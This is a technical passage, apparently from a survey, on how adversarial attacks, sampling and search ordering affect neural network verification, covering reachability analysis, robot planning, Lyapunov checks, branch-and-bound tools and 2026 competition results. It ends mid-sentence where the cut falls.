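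Each box takes little computation, but the bounds are loose. The function x − ReLU(x) has L = 1. On the interval from −1 to 1, its value at the centre is 0, so the bounds are −1 and 1. After a split at zero, the left half gives −1 to 0, which is exact, and the right half gives −0.5 to 0.5, although the function is 0 everywhere there. Each further round of splits in the right half reduces the remaining error by half. The bounds never become exact, because the same L is used even where the function is flat, whereas linear bounds needed only one split to become exact.

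Entesari and colleagues bound the reachable set of a controlled system one time step at a time, using simulated trajectories to reduce the wrapping effect. They simulate a set of runs and apply principal component analysis to the sampled states at each step to find the directions in which the states spread most. They then enclose the reachable set in a rectangle aligned with those directions. In the rotation example, the rectangle would follow the slanted one and add no extra area. Poor samples can only make the rectangle larger than necessary, because the method proves the limits in whichever directions it uses.

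The same trajectories supply the first incumbent, which is the lowest sampled value in the direction under study. The printed pseudocode applies the dynamics to the sampled states one time too many. This is probably a notation error, but an implementation that followed it literally could evaluate a state outside the current set. The value there might be too low, which could cause the search to discard the box that contains the minimum.

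Entesari and colleagues tested the method on a double integrator, a textbook system with a position and a speed, under a controller with 15 hidden neurons. Five steps required solving 20 optimisation problems.

| Tolerance ε | Time | Branches | Branches with a low-L controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 s | 1,100 | 200 |
| 0.01 | 1.20 s | 4,300 | 1,500 |
| 0.001 | 1.52 s | 8,800 | 2,900 |

Two earlier tools, Reach-LP and Reach-SDP, took 0.89 and 2.01 seconds. The last column comes from a second controller, trained to have a smaller Lipschitz constant. For the original controller, computing tighter bounds on each box roughly halved the number of branches but took longer overall, 2.38 seconds at the finest tolerance.

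A tolerance 100 times finer needed only eight times as many branches, so the search must have discarded most of the space early. In the worst case, the search can discard nothing and needs boxes with a diagonal of at most 2ε/L to close the gap. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and a search space with sides of length 1, that takes about 5,000 boxes in two dimensions and more than three trillion in six. The researchers also analysed a quadrotor with six state variables for 12 steps, but from a small starting box, at most 0.1 wide in any variable.

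The final set can be inaccurate even when the tolerance at each step is small, because the gap is measured between the new rectangle and the image of the previous rectangle, and the previous rectangle may already contain unreachable states.

### DeepNNC

Zhang, Ruan and Xu (2023), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems*, avoid the accumulation by bounding the state at each chosen time directly as a function of the starting state. Their tool, DeepNNC, treats the closed loop as a black box that it can only simulate. With one state variable, it simulates from both ends a and b of an interval and draws a line falling inwards from each value with slope L. The lines meet at the lowest value the function could have in between:

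(φ(a) + φ(b))/2 − L(b − a)/2,

where φ is the state at the chosen time. The next simulation starts from the point where they meet. DeepNNC stops when the lowest simulated value lies within ε of the lowest crossing. For several variables it nests these searches, so that each evaluation in the first variable requires a full search over the others. Ten points per variable would mean a million simulations for six variables.

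The researchers prove that φ has a Lipschitz constant if the plant and the controller do. Over one control step of length δ, the distance between two trajectories grows by at most the factor

(1 + L_u·L_n·δ)·exp(L_x·δ),

where L_n is the network's constant, and L_u and L_x describe how strongly the plant responds to the action and the state. These factors multiply over time. At 1.2 per step, 20 steps give a factor of 38, which would make the bounds very loose. DeepNNC therefore does not use this formula. It estimates L as the steepest slope between neighbouring evaluated points, multiplied by a number r greater than 1.

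That estimate undermines the guarantee. Zhang and colleagues state that DeepNNC is sound at every iteration, but their proof assumes that L is large enough, which they show only in the limit of infinitely many evaluations. The one-input function used earlier, ReLU(x) − 2.2·ReLU(x − 0.5) + 0.2, shows the problem. Its values at −1 and 1 are 0.2 and 0.1, which give a slope of magnitude 0.05. With r = 1.5, the estimate of L is 0.075 and the upper limit for the maximum is 0.225. This is only 0.025 above the best evaluated value, 0.2, so a search with ε = 0.05 would stop there. The true maximum is 0.7, at x = 0.5, and the true L is 1.2.

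DeepNNC took less than four seconds on each of 24 combinations of six small benchmarks and four types of controller. Zhang and colleagues report that it was on average 768 times faster than ReachNN\*, but a single run of 13,350 seconds accounts for more than two thirds of ReachNN\*'s total time. In the median pair of completed runs, DeepNNC was about 120 times faster.

ReachNN\* is a parallel version of *ReachNN* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2019), which replaces the controller with a polynomial over a small region. ReachNN also combines samples with a Lipschitz constant, but uses them to bound the polynomial's error. In general, if the error is at most e at every sample, every state in the region lies within distance d of a sample, and the error function has Lipschitz constant L, then the error is at most e + L·d throughout the region.

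Zhang and colleagues also compared the areas of the computed sets with the area covered by 1,000 simulated runs from a grid of starting states:

| Benchmark | Simulated runs | DeepNNC | Verisig 2.0 | ReachNN\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, sigmoid | 0.30 | 7.77 | 21 | 145 |
| 2, sigmoid | 5.73 | 12 | 52 | 114 |
| 5, sigmoid | 1.71 | 3.48 | 3.65 | 98 |
| 5, tanh | 1.27 | 3.43 | 3.80 | 78 |
| 6, sigmoid | 3.54 | 6.24 | 6.54 | 142 |
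| 6, tanh | 3.64 | 6.67 | 7.21 | 185 |

The simulated area is a reference for judging the areas in the other columns. On the first benchmark, DeepNNC's set is 26 times the simulated area, though without that comparison it would look nearly exact because it is much smaller than the others. On the other benchmarks, the ratio is between 1.8 and 2.7. Part of the difference may come from shape, since a box around a slanted set covers more area than the set even if all the box's limits are exact. All simulated states lay inside DeepNNC's sets, which is encouraging but does not prove that every reachable state does.

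In a final test on an aircraft model with 12 state variables, DeepNNC's estimated set lay entirely outside the safe range, and the researchers concluded that the system was unsafe. A single simulated trajectory would have been enough to show this.

### Planning with BaB-ND

Some applications need good samples more than a proof. A robot planning its next 20 pushes needs a low-cost sequence of actions, and it can use one that hasn't been proven optimal. The starting state is known, and the unknown input is the action sequence u. A learned network predicts how the scene responds to each action, and the total cost over all steps is a function f(u).

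*BAB-ND* (Shen, Yu and colleagues, 2024) searches this function with branch and bound. In each region of action sequences, the planner draws samples by the cross-entropy method (CEM), which repeatedly keeps the best samples and draws new ones around them. The lowest cost found anywhere is the incumbent, and the planner discards regions whose estimated lower bound exceeds it.

Samples also guide the branching. By default, three quarters of the regions chosen for splitting are those with the best sampled costs, and the planner draws the rest at random, favouring low bounds. To choose where to cut a region, it takes the best 1% of the samples and counts how many fall in the lower and upper half of each action variable. It cuts the variable with the largest value of

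width × |number in lower half − number in upper half|.

If nearly all the good samples lie in one half, the other half may soon have a bound high enough to discard.

In this setting, ordinary bound propagation produced extremely loose bounds after passing through 20 copies of the network. Shen and colleagues stopped the propagation at an intermediate layer instead of continuing to the input, and took the limits on that layer's neurons from the lowest and highest values in the samples.

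A valid bound needs limits that enclose the neuron's true range, but the sampled limits lie inside it. In the one-input function above, suppose the samples are −0.8, 0 and 0.4. The second neuron's weighted sum then ranges from −1.3 to −0.1, so the planner would treat the neuron as inactive and compute a lower bound of 0.2, which is above the true minimum of 0.1. With an incumbent of 0.15 from another region, the planner would discard the region that contains the best answer. Shen and colleagues accept this risk and say that planning does not require a strictly sound bound. As a result, the gap that BaB-ND computes does not certify that a plan is optimal or nearly optimal.

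The plans themselves were good. On a synthetic function with 16 local minima along each of 300 dimensions, BaB-ND ended 1.8 above the optimum, while two sampling planners ended 92 and 357 above it. The main tests were four manipulation tasks: pushing a T-shaped block past obstacles, merging two L-shaped blocks, threading a rope into a slot, and sorting objects. On the pushing task with the largest model and 20 steps, the planned costs were as follows:

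| Planner | With obstacles | Without obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 60.3 | 60.6 |
| Path integral sampling (MPPI) | 45.6 | 26.1 |
| CEM alone | 38.9 | 26.0 |
| BaB-ND | 34.7 | 25.7 |

BaB-ND's advantage over CEM nearly disappears without obstacles, so its systematic search seems to matter most when the cost has jumps and dead ends. On the rope task, BaB-ND planned about as well as the two sampling planners. Its fixed overhead also makes it slower than plain sampling on small problems.

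Switching off the lower bounds raised the cost by about 1% on the pushing task and 8% on sorting. Choosing cuts by width alone, without the sample counts, raised it by 1% and 11%. These increases are modest given that the bounds removed an average of 87% of the search space within 20 rounds. Much of that space was probably poor enough that CEM would have abandoned it anyway.

The plans can be compared with proven optima on only six easy problems. Of 36 settings, an exact integer program solved these six to optimality within 300 seconds, found inferior solutions for three, and failed on the other 27. BaB-ND matched the optimum on all six, but so did both sampling planners. It is unknown how far the plans are from optimal on the harder problems.

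### Searching for failures of a Lyapunov condition

Reachable sets and plans cover a limited number of steps. To show that a system settles at an equilibrium in the long run, engineers use the energy-like function V described earlier, usually called a Lyapunov function. If V shrinks by at least a fixed fraction κ at every step, it tends to zero. Evaluating this condition once requires only a state and its successor, not a long simulation.

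The condition seldom holds on a whole box, because states near the edge may leave it. Li and colleagues therefore restrict it to states with V(x) below some level ρ. The verifier still searches the whole box B, but the requirement exempts states above the level. As a margin, this is

f(x) = max( min( (1 − κ)V(x) − V(g(x)), b(g(x)) ), V(x) − ρ ),

where b(y) measures how far y lies inside the box and is negative outside. A counterexample is a state below the level from which V fails to shrink enough or the system leaves the box.

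Counterexamples also limit the size of the region. If V fails to shrink enough at a state where V = 0.7, no level above 0.7 is valid. If the verifier also proves the condition for ρ = 0.5, the largest valid level lies between 0.5 and 0.7. An engineer can then look for violations with lower V, or try to prove a higher level.

Long simulations can supply candidate violations of the condition. If a trajectory starts below the level and later rises above it, or never approaches the equilibrium, at least one of its steps must violate the condition. For example, in the system x′ = x − ReLU(x), negative states never move, so no choice of V can work. A trajectory that settles provides little evidence about V, since it tests only the states it visits, most of which are close to the equilibrium.

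A violation may be due to V rather than the controller. For example, a system that sends (x₁, x₂) to (2x₂, 0) reaches the origin within two steps from anywhere. But V = x₁² + x₂² rises from 1 to 4 on the way from (0, 1) to (2, 0), so an attack would refute it at once. If we use V = x₁² + 8x₂² instead, V at least halves at every step. A successful attack on V therefore shows that this proof of stability fails, but the engineer needs a simulation to find out whether the system itself is unstable.

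In continuous time, the condition is on the rate at which V changes, which the verifier can compute at a state without simulating anything. Li and colleagues' version also requires the dynamics to point inwards wherever the region meets the sides of the box. Random samples from the interior almost never land exactly on a side, so an attack has to search the sides separately.

If an outside disturbance w acts on the system, the attack searches over states and disturbances together. The condition then allows V to grow by at most ν per step, and the region remains closed if ν ≤ κρ. With κ = 0.1 and ρ = 1, the disturbance may add up to 0.1 to V at each step, the same amount the controller removes at the edge of the region.

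### When a simulation is not a valid bound

A simulated trajectory gives a primal bound only if the system being verified could follow it. Rounding in the network's arithmetic can make the simulation deviate slightly from such a trajectory, but three other errors are usually larger.

Numerical integration approximates a continuous system in small time steps, and steps that are too long can produce behaviour the real system doesn't have. Take the equation dx/dt = −10x, whose solution decays quickly to zero. Euler's method, which assumes that the rate stays constant during each step, multiplies the state by −1.5 for steps of 0.25 seconds. Starting at 1, the simulated state goes to −1.5 and then 2.25, while the true state after the same half second is about 0.007. An attack using this simulation would falsely report a violation of the limit |x| ≤ 1.2. If a solver guarantees that the simulated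 margin is off by at most e, then the simulated margin plus e is a valid primal bound. With e = 0.05, a simulated margin of −0.2 proves a violation, but −0.02 does not, because the true margin could still be positive.

When the state is recorded only at intervals, the samples still give a valid primal bound, because the lowest margin at ten recorded moments can't be below the lowest margin over the whole run. A dual bound for those ten moments, however, doesn't cover the time between them. The quadrotor analysis in ReachLipBnB, for example, uses a model that moves in steps of 0.1 seconds.

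A learned model raises a harder problem, because its errors have no guaranteed limit. BaB-ND correctly computes a plan's cost under the model, but Shen and colleagues note that a push the model predicts will reach the target may overshoot in reality. If the model is wrong by up to d per step and the system magnifies differences by a factor L at each step, the error after T steps can reach d(1 + L + … + Lᵀ⁻¹). With d = 1 cm, L = 1.2 and T = 20, that is almost 1.9 metres. For the sorting task, the researchers had the robot observe the scene and plan again after each push. This stops the error from building up, but the original plan still doesn't give a bound for the real system.

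Leaving disturbances out of a simulation is sometimes harmless. If the requirement allows any wind up to 5 m/s, still air is a permitted case, so the simulated margin is a valid primal bound, though probably a loose one, since the worst wind may give a much lower margin. The bound is invalid if the simulated case is not permitted, for instance if the requirement covers only winds of at least 2 m/s, or if the simulator draws gusts from a bell curve and one exceeds the limit. If the real system is subject to a disturbance that the requirement omits, the proof has the same flaw as the simulation. An engineer can replay a suspected violation on the real machine or a better simulator, but has no comparably quick test for a proof about the wrong system.

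## How much verification time do attacks save?

A successful attack can end a verification run within seconds. But the verifier has to run the attack before it knows whether a counterexample exists, so it spends the same time on every question where the attack finds nothing. Suppose the attack takes A seconds per question and refutes a share q of the questions, and the rest of the verifier would have needed S seconds on average for each of those. The average saving per question is then

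qS − A,

and the attack pays for itself if q > A/S.

For example, suppose 20 of 100 questions have a counterexample. A 2-second attack, run on all 100, refutes 18 of them, and the search would have needed 60 seconds for each of those 18. The attack takes 200 seconds and saves 1,080, a net gain of 880. If the other 82 questions also take 60 seconds each, the whole set takes 5,120 seconds instead of 6,000, which is 15% less. The attack breaks even if it refutes 2/60 of the questions, so it would lose time if it refuted fewer than four in 100.

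We can use the same reasoning to decide when to stop attacking. Attacking each of the 82 remaining questions for another 2 seconds would take 164 seconds, so the longer attack would have to refute at least three more questions to save time.

The time an attack saves depends on the rest of the verifier. If the verifier's search also tests inputs, it may soon find the same counterexample, and the attack saves little. If the search would have reached its time limit, the attack saves all of that time and gives the user an answer they would not have had. The number of questions settled is therefore often more informative than the average time.

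The model can also be used to choose which stage to run first. If one pass of bound propagation takes B seconds and proves a share p of the questions, attacking first takes A + (1 − q)B seconds on average, and proving first takes B + (1 − p)A. Attacking first is faster if q/A > p/B, so the stage that settles more questions per second should run first. If bound propagation in the example took half a second and proved 40% of the questions, the two stages would take 1.7 seconds on average with the proof first and 2.4 seconds with the attack first.

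Attacks save no time when the requirement is true, because a failed attack doesn't raise any dual bound. A proof that takes 5,000 subproblems without an attack takes the same 5,000 with one, plus the time for the attack. The order in which the verifier works on the subproblems doesn't change their number either, provided that each choice of split depends only on the subproblem itself. Samples can shorten such a proof only if the verifier uses them for something other than finding a counterexample. Marabou, for example, uses the phase flips that DeepSoI has tried to choose which neurons to split.

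### Likely labels first

A verifier can also look for counterexamples without a separate attack, by starting with the parts of the problem most likely to contain one. Guo, Wan and colleagues applied this idea to the labels of image classifiers in *Eager Falsification for Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2021). They split a robustness question into one question per wrong label, which asks whether any allowed image can receive that label. Proving robustness requires a "no" for every label, so the verifier can stop at the first "yes".

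They rank the labels by "label affinity". Bound propagation gives each label's score a range, from l to u, over all allowed images. If r is the correct label and s a wrong one, then

affinity of s = u_s − l_r, provided that u_s ≥ l_r.

If u_s is below l_r, no allowed image can receive label s, so the method drops s. In an example from the paper, the correct label's score lies between 1 and 14, and three wrong labels have ranges of 4 to 24, −4 to 8, and −11 to 0. The first has an affinity of 23 and the second has an affinity of 7, so they rank in that order. The method drops the third because its score never exceeds 0, which is below the correct label's minimum of 1. The algorithm then passes the remaining labels to an existing verifier in ranked order and stops at the first counterexample.

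The negated affinity is a rough dual bound on the margin between the two labels. Ranking labels by affinity therefore puts the lowest dual bound first, and a dropped label is one whose bound already proves that part of the requirement.

The ranking can change with the size of the allowed perturbation. For one picture of a 7, the bounds ranked 3 first when ε = 5 and 9 first when ε = 7. In tests on six networks, higher-ranked labels usually had counterexamples more often than lower-ranked ones. But on one network, the fourth-ranked label had them more often than the first when ε = 3, which the researchers attribute to loose bounds.

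Guo and colleagues added the method to four verifiers and tested it on 100 MNIST images. They report an "acceleration rate", which is the old time divided by the new time, minus one. The highest rate, 218, came with DeepZ, a sound but incomplete verifier, on a network with 5,704 neurons. DeepZ proved all 100 images robust, so there was nothing to falsify. The bounds computed for the ranking ruled out every wrong label in 10.5 seconds, replacing 2,362 seconds of work by DeepZ.

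Results on a network with 3,604 neurons show how the saving changes with ε. The last column includes the time for ranking.

| ε | Images proven robust, of 100 | DeepZ alone | With eager falsification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 136 s | 5 s |
| 7 | 98 | 147 s | 13 s |
| 15 | 89 | 176 s | 90 s |
| 25 | 29 | 203 s | 209 s |
| 35 | 0 | 436 s | 441 s |

Eager falsification saved the most time when nearly every image was robust, and none when few were. When ε is large, many labels may have counterexamples, so a verifier is likely to find one early whatever order it checks the labels in. An incomplete verifier such as DeepZ may also return "unknown" for a label, and the algorithm then has to try the next one.

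MIPVerify, the exact verifier, reached a rate of 36.6 on the smallest network at ε = 1, again mainly because the ranking step discarded labels. Neurify already discards impossible labels, so Guo and colleagues attribute its rate of up to 4.55 to label order alone. That is doubtful, because label order can't shorten the proof for a robust image, and the highest rates again came at small ε, where few images should have counterexamples. Some of the gain may come from the researchers' faster code for computing bounds, which they wrote because Neurify's method became slow on larger networks.

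### Promising branches first

Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, apply a similar ranking to the subproblems of branch and bound. Their tool, ABONN, gives each undecided subproblem a score for its "counterexample potentiality":

score = λ·(depth / K) + (1 − λ)·(dual bound / lowest dual bound).

The depth is the number of splits that led to the subproblem, and K is the number of ReLU neurons in the network. Both dual bounds are negative, so the second fraction lies between 0 and 1 and is highest for the subproblem with the lowest bound. Greater depth raises a subproblem's priority because splitting tightens the relaxation, so a bound that is still negative after many splits is less likely to be a false alarm.

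With the default λ of 0.5, however, depth hardly affects the score. On a network with 6,244 neurons, ten splits add less than 0.001. ABONN therefore ranks subproblems almost entirely by their dual bounds, much as eager falsification ranks labels.

ABONN runs no separate attack. It only tests the input that the bound calculation suggests for each subproblem. If that input is a real counterexample, the score becomes +∞, and if the dual bound is positive, the score becomes −∞. The search uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs:

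1. Start at the original problem. At each subproblem that already has two parts, move to the part with the larger value of score + c·√(2 ln N / n), where N is the number of subproblems in the whole branch and n the number in that part.
2. On reaching a subproblem without parts, split it on a neuron and compute a dual bound for each part.
3. Test the suggested inputs, and stop if one is a counterexample.
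4. Pass the higher of the two new scores up the tree, so that each subproblem carries the best score found below it. Then return to step 1.

The square root favours less explored parts of the search. With the default c of 0.2, if one part of a 101-subproblem branch contains 80 subproblems and the other 20, the smaller part gets a bonus 0.07 larger. ABONN explores the smaller part next unless its score is more than 0.07 below the larger part's. If every remaining subproblem scores −∞, ABONN has proven the requirement.

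In a small example from the paper, the original problem has a dual bound of −2.7 and its two parts have bounds of −2.52 and −2.65. A breadth-first search, which finishes each level of the tree before starting the next, splits both parts. ABONN splits the part with the bound of −2.65 first and finds a counterexample in one of its halves, which saves two bound calculations.

Oliva, the tool presented in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, uses the same score in two searches. The greedy version always moves to the part with the higher score, which leads it to the highest-scoring open subproblem in the tree. Depth hardly affects the score, so this is nearly always the subproblem with the lowest dual bound. Greedy Oliva is therefore close to the best-first search that optimisation solvers have long used.

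The other version borrows from simulated annealing. At each fork, it picks a part at random with probability exp(−d/T), where d is the difference between the two parts' scores. The temperature T starts at 1 and falls by 1% per round. If the scores differ by 0.1, the lower-scoring part has a 45% chance at the start and about 6.5% after 300 rounds. The search therefore explores widely at first and then concentrates on the highest scores.

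Both research groups compared their tools with breadth-first search, using the same bounds and the same rule for choosing neurons to split. They also ran alpha-beta-CROWN, and the Oliva tests included NeuralSAT, a verifier from George Mason University that combines bounds with techniques from logic solvers. All the questions concerned robustness, on two MNIST networks and three CIFAR-10 networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. The tools settled these numbers of questions:

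| Test | Questions | Breadth-first | alpha-beta-CROWN | NeuralSAT | New tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABONN, MNIST | 216 | 154 | 139 | – | 149 |
| ABONN, CIFAR-10 | 336 | 76 | 110 | – | 248 |
| Oliva, MNIST | 178 | 161 | 131 | 153 | 162 greedy, 152 annealing |
| Oliva, CIFAR-10 | 512 | 115 | 176 | 190 | 377 greedy, 358 annealing |

On CIFAR-10, ABONN and greedy Oliva each settled more than three times as many questions as breadth-first search, while on MNIST the search order made little difference. One possible reason is that a breadth-first search with time for 1,000 subproblems gets only about nine splits deep, and on a large network the relaxation may still be too loose at that depth for the suggested inputs to be real counterexamples. An ordered search can use the same time to follow a few branches much deeper.

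Greedy Oliva's speedup over breadth-first search had a median of 2.2, a mean of 7.3 and a maximum of 81, on a CIFAR-10 network. On the two MNIST networks, the medians were 1.04 and 1.10. In the worst case, also on MNIST, Oliva took about 50 times as long as breadth-first search, although the paper argues that changing the order should not slow the search much. ABONN's abstract gives maximum speedups of 15.2 on MNIST and 24.7 on CIFAR-10, but the body of the paper describes the CIFAR-10 speedups as around 20 to 80.

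Fukuda and colleagues plot the times for violated and proven requirements separately on two of their networks. On the smaller MNIST network, ABONN was faster than breadth-first search on violated requirements and about equally fast on proven ones, as expected. On the deepest CIFAR-10 network, it was clearly faster on violated requirements, where breadth-first search often used the full 1,000 seconds. It was also faster on proven ones, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that the new search order led the splitting rule to choose better neurons. But in the algorithm as printed, the rule depends only on the phases already fixed in a subproblem, so both searches should build the same tree for a proof. Their program may pass information between subproblems in a way the printed algorithm omits, or the difference may have another cause. The Oliva paper also reports that its tool is particularly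 efficient on violated requirements.

The comparison with alpha-beta-CROWN is less informative because both groups ran their tests on a machine with eight processor cores and list no graphics processor, which alpha-beta-CROWN needs for much of its speed. The order in which subproblems are processed probably also matters less on a graphics processor, because a batch of 4,096 subproblems can cover every combination of twelve splits at once.

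NeuralSAT began with a random attack in the Oliva tests to catch easy violations. Greedy Oliva still settled 226 questions that NeuralSAT did not, and NeuralSAT settled 30 that greedy Oliva did not. So ordering the search may still help after a quick attack, although the two tools differ in many other ways.

The Oliva paper also compares the annealing version with ABONN on 34 violated requirements. On those that took more than 300 seconds, repeated annealing runs often found a counterexample where ABONN failed. But the repeated runs use several times the computation, so a fair comparison would give ABONN the same total time.

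### Competition results

The 2026 verification competition ran every tool on a common set of questions. It awarded no points for speed, so the scores show which questions each tool settled but not how many seconds an attack saved. The regular track had 3,373 questions. According to Ladner and colleagues, the tools that found the most violations were:

| Tool | Violated | Proven |
|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 1,182 | 1,982 |
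| Vibecheck | 1,161 | 1,947 |
| PyRAT | 1,093 | 1,586 |
| n2v | 1,045 | 632 |
| Bright | 1,022 | 1,026 |
| SuperSimple | 1,007 | 544 |
| NeuralSAT | 998 | 1,639 |
| NNV | 963 | 1,028 |

Vibecheck is a new verifier that researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. PyRAT comes from the French research institute CEA-List, and Bright from the University of Kent.

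These eight tools differed by less than a quarter in the number of violations they found, but by a factor of more than three in the number of proofs. SuperSimple, which runs PGD and then bound propagation without any splitting, found 85% as many violations as alpha-beta-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. It entered 17 benchmarks, compared with 24 for alpha-beta-CROWN, and ran on a machine without a graphics processor, so 85% probably understates what a simple attack can do. Attacks cannot shorten proofs, which is where the verifiers differ most. As in 2025, the best tools combined branch and bound with bound propagation on graphics processors.

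The results for individual benchmarks are similar. The table below lists SuperSimple's counts beside alpha-beta-CROWN's, and the last column gives the share of all questions that SuperSimple's PGD stage refuted.

| Benchmark | Violations found | Requirements proven | Refuted by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 38 of 47 | 54 of 139 | 20% |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 50% |
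| Challenging certified training | 11 of 11 | 0 of 27 | 18% |
| CIFAR-100 | 33 of 33 | 0 of 127 | 16.5% |
| CORA's image classifiers | 126 of 127 | 21 of 25 | 70% |

The last column gives an upper limit on the time saved. CIFAR-100 has 200 questions with a limit of 100 seconds each. Even if every violated question would have run to its limit without the attack, PGD could save no more than 3,300 of the 20,000 seconds allowed. The CORA benchmark allows about 30 seconds for each of its 180 questions, so PGD could save up to 3,780 of 5,400 seconds. The actual savings are lower because a search without PGD would still find some of the counterexamples.

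Results from nnenum, an older verifier from Stony Brook University, suggest how much a search can find without an attack. Its competition description mentions no attack stage. On the aircraft networks, it found 44 violations to SuperSimple's 38. On the CORA benchmark, both tools proved 21 requirements, but nnenum found only 1 violation to SuperSimple's 126. When a network has only five inputs, a search may therefore find most counterexamples without PGD, in which case PGD can only save time. With hundreds or thousands of inputs and a 30-second limit, the verifier may need PGD to reach an answer. However, the two tools differ in more than their attacks, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap PGD explains.

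ACT's results are a rough test of the ordering methods, since its search draws on eager falsification, ABONN and Oliva. ACT found 46 of the 47 violations on the aircraft networks. But on CIFAR-100 it found 14 while SuperSimple found 33, and on the CORA benchmark it found 4 while SuperSimple found 126. A good search order therefore doesn't seem to replace a gradient attack on images. ACT also proved only two requirements on the CORA benchmark, so part of its poor result there is probably unrelated to its search for counterexamples.

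### How the choice of questions affects the results

The share of questions an attack can refute depends heavily on how the benchmark's designers chose the questions. Many designers first try an attack or a quick proof and discard any questions it settles.

The competition's vision-transformer benchmark is an extreme case. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and learns how they relate to one another, and its many nonlinear operations make it hard to verify. The alpha-beta-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, took CIFAR-10 images and allowed each pixel to change by up to 1/255. It removed every image for which PGD found a counterexample in 100 steps with 1,000 restarts, and every image that a simple form of bound propagation could prove robust. It then drew 100 of the remaining images for each of two networks. A similar PGD attack in a verifier can refute almost none of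 these instances, so q is close to zero and the attack only adds time.

For CIFAR-100, the same team removed the images that CROWN could prove robust but kept a small proportion with known counterexamples, about 18%, to help expose unsound verifiers. This filter largely explains why SuperSimple, whose proofs begin with CROWN, proved nothing there. The designers also chose the 18%, so it is weak evidence of how often these networks have counterexamples on ordinary images.

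Suppose that out of 1,000 unfiltered images, a quick proof settles 500, PGD refutes 200, and 300 are hard. PGD refutes 20% of the full set. If the designers remove only the easy proofs, it refutes 40% of what remains, and if they also remove the images that PGD refutes, it refutes none. How useful the attack looks therefore depends on which images the designers remove, even when the attack and network stay the same.

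Other benchmarks shift the balance in different ways:

- For a benchmark on power grids, the designers adjusted the size of the input changes and the permitted error according to whether simple PGD could easily find a counterexample. They describe the result as robust against that attack.
- In a benchmark built from logic puzzles, exactly half of the 100 puzzles have a solution, and each solution is a counterexample. The designers therefore fixed the share of violated questions in advance.
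- For Relusplitter, the designers rewrite existing networks so that more neurons are unstable while the function stays the same. The rewriting makes proofs harder, but an attack still faces the same function. It therefore tends to increase S, the search time that a successful attack saves.

Selection by running time has a similar effect. For the certified-training benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen ran alpha-beta-CROWN on 60,000 questions with a limit of 1,000 seconds, and about 5% timed out. He then selected ten questions for each of six networks, including three that had timed out and three that had taken between 100 and 1,000 seconds, so timeouts make up 30% of the benchmark. Refuting one of these hard questions with an attack saves far more time than refuting a typical question about the same networks.

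For the Oliva tests, the researchers chose ε for each image by binary search, stopping when breadth-first search needed at least one split. They raised ε if breadth-first search proved the requirement immediately and lowered it if it found a counterexample immediately. This filter selects questions where the order of the search can matter, so the reported speedups don't apply to a typical set of images, many of which a verifier may settle before it builds a tree. The filter also didn't use PGD, which might quickly find counterexamples for some of the questions on which Oliva gained the most.

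None of these experiments isolates the effect of an attack by running the same verifier with and without it on the same questions. BaB-Attack's running times don't measure this effect either, because they cover only images that PGD had already failed to refute. The test would be simple to run, since alpha-beta-CROWN lets users skip the attack. Researchers could run the verifier on an unfiltered set of questions, once with the default attack and once without it. They would need to report violated and proven requirements separately, and to count timeouts instead of hiding them in an average.

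## Can sampling make a verifier's answer wrong?

A verifier is wrong if it reports a requirement as proven when some allowed input violates it, or if it reports an invalid counterexample. The user can catch the second mistake by running the network on the counterexample. A false proof is much harder to notice because it gives the user no specific input to check. Whether samples can cause a false proof depends on how the verifier uses them.

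### Choosing what to search

A branch-and-bound proof requires a valid dual bound for each discarded subproblem, and the subproblems must together cover the whole input set. Splitting on any neuron preserves this coverage, because every input has either z ≥ 0 or z ≤ 0 at that neuron. The verifier can therefore use samples to choose which neuron to split and which subproblem to process next without making the proof invalid. A bad choice lengthens the search, and at worst the verifier returns "unknown".

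Samples can also help to choose the slopes α and multipliers β in bound propagation, since every permitted value gives a valid bound.

Coverage fails if the search drops undecided subproblems, which is why BaB-Attack's beam search cannot prove a requirement.

### An incumbent recorded too low

When the verifier computes the minimum margin, an error in the incumbent's margin affects which subproblems it discards. Take the one-input function from earlier,

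f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2.2·ReLU(x − 0.5) + 0.2, for x between −1 and 1,

which has its minimum of 0.1 at x = 1. Suppose a faulty attack steps outside the interval to x = 1.05 and records a margin of 0.04. After the split at x = 0.5, the two parts have dual bounds of 0.2 and 0.1. Both exceed 0.04, so the verifier discards them and reports a minimum of 0.04. No allowed input reaches that value, but it is still a correct lower bound.

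This is true in general. GEAR's guarantee still holds if v, the lowest threshold the verifier has used for discarding, takes the place of the incumbent's margin:

min(v, lowest open dual bound) ≤ true minimum,

because every discarded subproblem had a dual bound of at least v. No input has to reach v.

Correcting the incumbent afterwards can make the bound false. Suppose a final check finds that x = 1.05 is not allowed and replaces it with the next best sample, which has a margin of 0.2. No open subproblems remain, so the verifier would report 0.2 as the proven minimum, which is too high. It has to either keep 0.04 in the formula or reopen the subproblems it discarded because of the faulty value.

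In the yes-or-no task the threshold stays at zero, so recording 0.04 instead of 0.2 does not change the answer. Recording −0.04 would produce a false counterexample, and an inaccurate simulation of a controlled system can cause the same error.

### Phases fixed by observation

If every sample of the same function lies left of 0.5, diving fixes the second neuron as inactive and excludes the minimum at x = 1. The dual bound of 0.2 is correct for the remaining part of the interval but would be false for the whole interval.

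A proof based on diving therefore also has to cover the opposite phases. With k fixed neurons there are 2ᵏ − 1 other combinations, but k additional subproblems are enough to cover them. For three neurons they are:

1. the first neuron in the opposite phase;
2. the first as observed, the second in the opposite phase;
3. the first two as observed, the third in the opposite phase.

An input that departs from the observed phases belongs to the subproblem for the first neuron where it departs. Fixing 500 neurons therefore creates 500 additional subproblems, for 501 in total. Their difficulty varies, and the first additional one may be almost as hard as the original problem because it restricts only one neuron and leaves the other 499 free.

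### Sampled ranges as neuron bounds

BaB-ND uses sampled ranges as neuron limits for planning, which doesn't require a proof. Sampled ranges are narrower than proven limits, so they make the relaxation tighter, but in a verifier they can directly produce a false proof.

Consider a function with 100 inputs, each between −1 and 1:

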